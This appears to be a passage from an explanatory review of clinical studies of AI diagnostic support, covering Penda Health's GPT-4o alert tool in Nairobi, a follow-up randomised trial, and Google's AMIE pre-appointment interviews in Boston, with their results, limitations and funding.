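Penda tracked the share of visits in which the last alert of any kind was still red, meaning that GPT-4o still rated the problem as unresolved. At the start, this share was between 35% and 40% in both groups, and it was hardly lower for clinicians who could see the alerts than for those who couldn't. Penda reviewed the alerts and judged them generally sound, so clinicians were either missing good advice or ignoring it.

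Some of the causes were technical. The software had slowed as more clinicians used it, and alerts arrived too late or not at all. Penda's engineers cut the average response time to under three seconds. Some clinicians also wrote their notes after the patient had gone to collect medicines, so Penda coached them to write during the visit. From March, respected colleagues in each clinic explained the tool and coached others, and every clinician with the tool was told what share of their red alerts remained unresolved and how they ranked among their peers.

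After that, the share of visits left in red fell to about 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% among the others. The reduction in treatment errors was 4.3% in February (interval −3.0 to 11.1) and 12.7% in the main period. The coaching probably helped, but Penda also improved the software over the same weeks, and no group received only one of the two. The coaching didn't reach everyone, and the clinicians who left the most alerts unresolved got worse again towards the end.

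Diagnostic errors were more common when a red alert went unresolved. Physician raters found the diagnosis wrong or incomplete in 46.2% of visits in which the last alert about it was red, 35.3% when it was yellow and 20.5% when it was green. A green alert did not reliably confirm a clinician's decision, since about a third of treatment plans with one were still wrong or incomplete. For tests, error rates were similar whatever the colour, at 29.4% for red, 32.5% for yellow and 30.7% for green.

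### Did patients get better?

Penda's staff phoned patients eight days after their visit and reached about 38% of them. Of those, 3.8% in the group with the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that chance could easily explain. Patients' reports may also be a poor guide to the quality of care. Patients who received an unsuitable medicine were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9%) than those who received only suitable ones (12.3%), perhaps because they got the medicine they wanted.

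Staff filed 12 safety reports during the study, seven about patients in the group with the tool and five about patients in the group without it. Each group had one death. A young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat died after seeing a clinician without the tool. Software that the clinician couldn't see had raised several red alerts about the patient's heart and lungs. An infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died after seeing a clinician who had the tool. It had recommended oxygen, but this was early in the rollout, when alerts didn't appear reliably, and nobody knows whether the clinician saw them. The reviewers found no case in which the tool's advice had caused harm. But staff file reports when they notice that something went wrong, so the reports could easily miss harm from wrong advice that nobody suspected.

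OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, paid for the study. Seven of the 18 authors worked there, and the company helped with the analysis and writing and selected the physicians who rated the visits. The raters didn't know about the tool or which group each record came from, which limits how much OpenAI's involvement could have affected their ratings.

### The randomised trial that followed

The global health organisation PATH then sponsored an independent trial of AI Consult, funded by the Gates Foundation. The trial covered more than 9,600 patients in Penda's 16 clinics and was published in *Nature Medicine* in summer 2026. Its main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, including death and unresolved symptoms. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* reports that treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians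 had the tool and 2.0% of those whose clinicians did not, but the difference was not statistically significant.

WEMU's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026), an NPR radio report, instead reports a 23% decrease in treatment failures, which was also not significant. The researchers may have adjusted for differences between clinics, which can turn a small increase into a decrease, but neither account explains the mismatch. Neither result shows that the tool helped or harmed patients.

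If the two groups were equal in size, 2.2% and 2.0% would be about 106 and 96 patients. By a rough calculation, those numbers are consistent with anything from about a sixth fewer failures with the tool to nearly half more, and the true range is wider because each clinician treated many patients. Bilal Mateen, a senior author of the trial and PATH's chief AI officer, told NPR that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference, which is more than fourteen times the number in this one. Many primary care patients have illnesses that get better whatever the clinician does, so even a large improvement in decisions may change few outcomes within two weeks.

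Six Kenyan family physicians, who didn't know which clinicians had the tool, rated notes and treatment plans higher when clinicians had it. This agrees with the earlier study, and OpenAI had not chosen these raters. As in that study, though, the notes may have improved more than the care did. The two groups prescribed antibiotics about equally often, but antibiotic costs were lower with the tool, which is evidence that it changed prescriptions as well as notes. Patients in both groups were equally satisfied, and the tool cost 4 cents per patient.

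Both Kenyan studies may understate how much the tool can help clinicians who have never used one. Penda's clinicians had been able to use the earlier version since 2024, and clinicians with and without the new one worked side by side. One clinician in the 2025 study thought that colleagues without the tool had picked up better note-taking from those who had it. On the other hand, Penda had its own engineers, quality managers and coaches, which many clinics lack. Richard Riley of the University of Birmingham, another senior author of the trial, says that researchers still need to evaluate whether the results apply to richer countries, where the standard of care is already high.

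### Patients who spoke to a chatbot before their appointment

At Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, a model interviewed patients itself, whereas the model in Nairobi read the clinician's notes. Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, tested a newer version of AMIE, the Google system that had helped internists with published diagnostic puzzles. It ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro for the first 50 patients and on the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash after that.

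Between April and November 2025, 100 adults with urgent care appointments typed answers to AMIE's questions up to five days beforehand. AMIE then listed conditions that might explain their symptoms and, if they asked, topics their doctor might want to discuss. Another physician watched each conversation live and could stop it if the patient seemed at risk or in distress, but none had to be stopped. These physicians interjected three times, once because AMIE had treated a past operation as upcoming. The patient's own doctor or nurse practitioner received the transcript, a summary and AMIE's list of diagnoses before the appointment.

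Eight weeks later, three internists who had not seen AMIE's answers read each patient's records and decided on a final diagnosis. Two patients had missed their appointments, which left 98. AMIE's list of up to seven conditions included the final diagnosis for 88 patients (90%). The final diagnosis was among the first three conditions for 73 (75%) and in first place for 55 (56%).

The 90% may be too high, because the final diagnosis was not always independent of AMIE. For 52 of the 98 patients, no test confirmed the diagnosis, and the internists often had to rely on the opinion of a clinician who had been sent AMIE's list. If AMIE had suggested a viral infection and the clinician agreed and recorded it, AMIE would count as right. AMIE did somewhat better on the 52 patients than on the 46 with a confirming test, though the difference was not significant.

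Physicians who didn't know the source also compared AMIE's diagnoses and plans with those of the patients' clinicians. They found no significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses or in how safe and appropriate the plans were, but they rated the clinicians' plans as more practical and cost-effective. The researchers had cut the two lists of diagnoses to the same length so that AMIE would not be rated higher for naming more conditions. The evaluators made a guess about the source in 84% of cases. They were right in 59% of all cases, or about 70% of the cases where they guessed, which is better than chance, so some may have recognised AMIE's style.

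The comparison doesn't show how AMIE would do against a clinician working without it, because the clinicians could consult AMIE's notes. They could also examine the patient and read the medical records, while AMIE had only the typed conversation. In earlier studies with actors as patients, AMIE matched or outperformed primary care doctors who also had to communicate by text, but its lead disappeared when doctors could work as they normally do.

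The study also had no group of patients who went to their appointment without talking to AMIE, so it can't show whether the conversation led to better diagnoses. It excluded people who were pregnant, had a mental health complaint or needed emergency care, and participants needed a computer. Alphabet, Google's parent company, funded the study.

Brodeur and colleagues cite several earlier studies with real patients. In one, patients gave their history to an LLM before seeing a specialist, which made the consultation more efficient. Another looked back at virtual urgent care visits and found that an AI system's plans could be useful, but that system combined older machine-learning models with fixed rules and was not an LLM.

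### How clinicians check advice with a patient in the room

In a real clinic, a clinician who doubts a suggestion can gather information that a vignette doesn't include. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer at Penda, told NPR about a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. She thought he had a cold, but a yellow alert flagged his high heart rate and advised her to check his heart. When she listened, she heard a whoosh, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect. The alert was useful because it told her what to examine, and she could check within a minute whether it was worth following. She finds the tool's recommendations helpful about half the time and seldom wrong.

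The Boston doctors described a similar change. In interviews, the ten who had seen the most patients in the study said their appointments had shifted from gathering information to verifying it. A doctor can, for example, ask whether the pain really began on Tuesday or press where it hurts. They compared AMIE's summaries to the work of a third-year medical student, which a supervising doctor would expect to check. The physicians who had watched the conversations were more worried, and warned that doctors might fixate on AMIE's suggestions.

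Sometimes clinicians did not read the advice, so nobody checked it. Clinicians returned surveys for 60 of the Boston appointments, and in 16 they said they had not had a chance to look at the transcript or summary. Staff had to email it to them, and some clinicians complained that it arrived when they weren't preparing for clinic, so they had to review the same patient twice. In the other 44 surveys, clinicians found it helpful 75% of the time and said it had probably or definitely changed what they did 57% of the time. The answers don't show whether those changes were improvements, and a doctor who had accepted a wrong suggestion would probably have answered the same way.

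In interviews about Penda's earlier tool, staff said they largely believed its answers, had become more confident in it over time and decided whether to use it based on how complex the case was. Staff rated its answers in 31% of cases, and 99.5% of those ratings were positive. Clinicians had to click for an opinion and presumably did so only when they wanted one, so the ratings leave out clinicians who were too sure of themselves to ask.

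### Do doctors lose skill?

In the AMA survey, 88% of doctors had at least some concern about losing skills to AI, especially those with ten years or less in practice, and 70% were very or somewhat concerned about skill loss among today's medical students and residents. These are opinions about the future from doctors who mostly use AI for reading and writing.

The Kenyan study offers some evidence in the other direction. Korom and colleagues looked at the first alert in each visit, which was based on what the clinician wrote before getting any advice about that patient. The share of visits in which this alert was red fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians with the tool, but stayed between 45% and 50% among those without it. Clinicians with the tool seem to have learned from earlier alerts to avoid some mistakes.

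That is weaker than evidence of better unaided diagnosis. GPT-4o did the marking, so clinicians may have learned which details in a note it marked highly, such as a full set of vital signs, and their managers were ranking them on a closely related measure. They also knew that the tool would check their work, which might have made them more or less careful. Finding out what they had learned would require taking the tool away and having physicians rate the next few weeks of visits. Eleven weeks is also too short to see a skill fade. Clinical officers with three years of academic training may have more to gain from constant correction, and less to lose, than senior physicians do.

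### What patients' visits have not yet tested

The Nairobi studies support the vignette trials' findings that access to a model can improve what clinicians write down and that clinicians ignore good advice. In Nairobi, they ignored less of it after Penda made the alerts faster and showed clinicians how often they left alerts unresolved.

Neither clinic produced an equivalent of the finding that the model alone outscores the doctor using it. Penda never treated GPT-4o's opinion as a complete answer to compare with the clinician's, and in Boston the doctors had information that AMIE lacked. The test of o1 on emergency records came closer, but the doctors in that test saw only text.

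The effect of wrong advice is harder to study with patients, because researchers can't ethically plant errors in their care. They can look for the model's own mistakes instead. The Kenyan error rates are net figures, so if the tool corrected ten diagnoses and made four correct ones wrong, the total would fall by six. No type of error became more common with the tool, which makes widespread harm unlikely, but we can't tell from these rates how many sound decisions clinicians gave up.

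The effect of written reasons is also unknown. Every clinician with AI Consult received alerts in the same format, each with a reason attached, so the studies can't separate the effect of the reason from that of the colour or the suggested action. The Boston researchers kept AMIE's step-by-step reasoning from the doctors because it was too long to read before an appointment. They later analysed it and found that AMIE became more confident as a conversation went on, whether or not its diagnosis was right.
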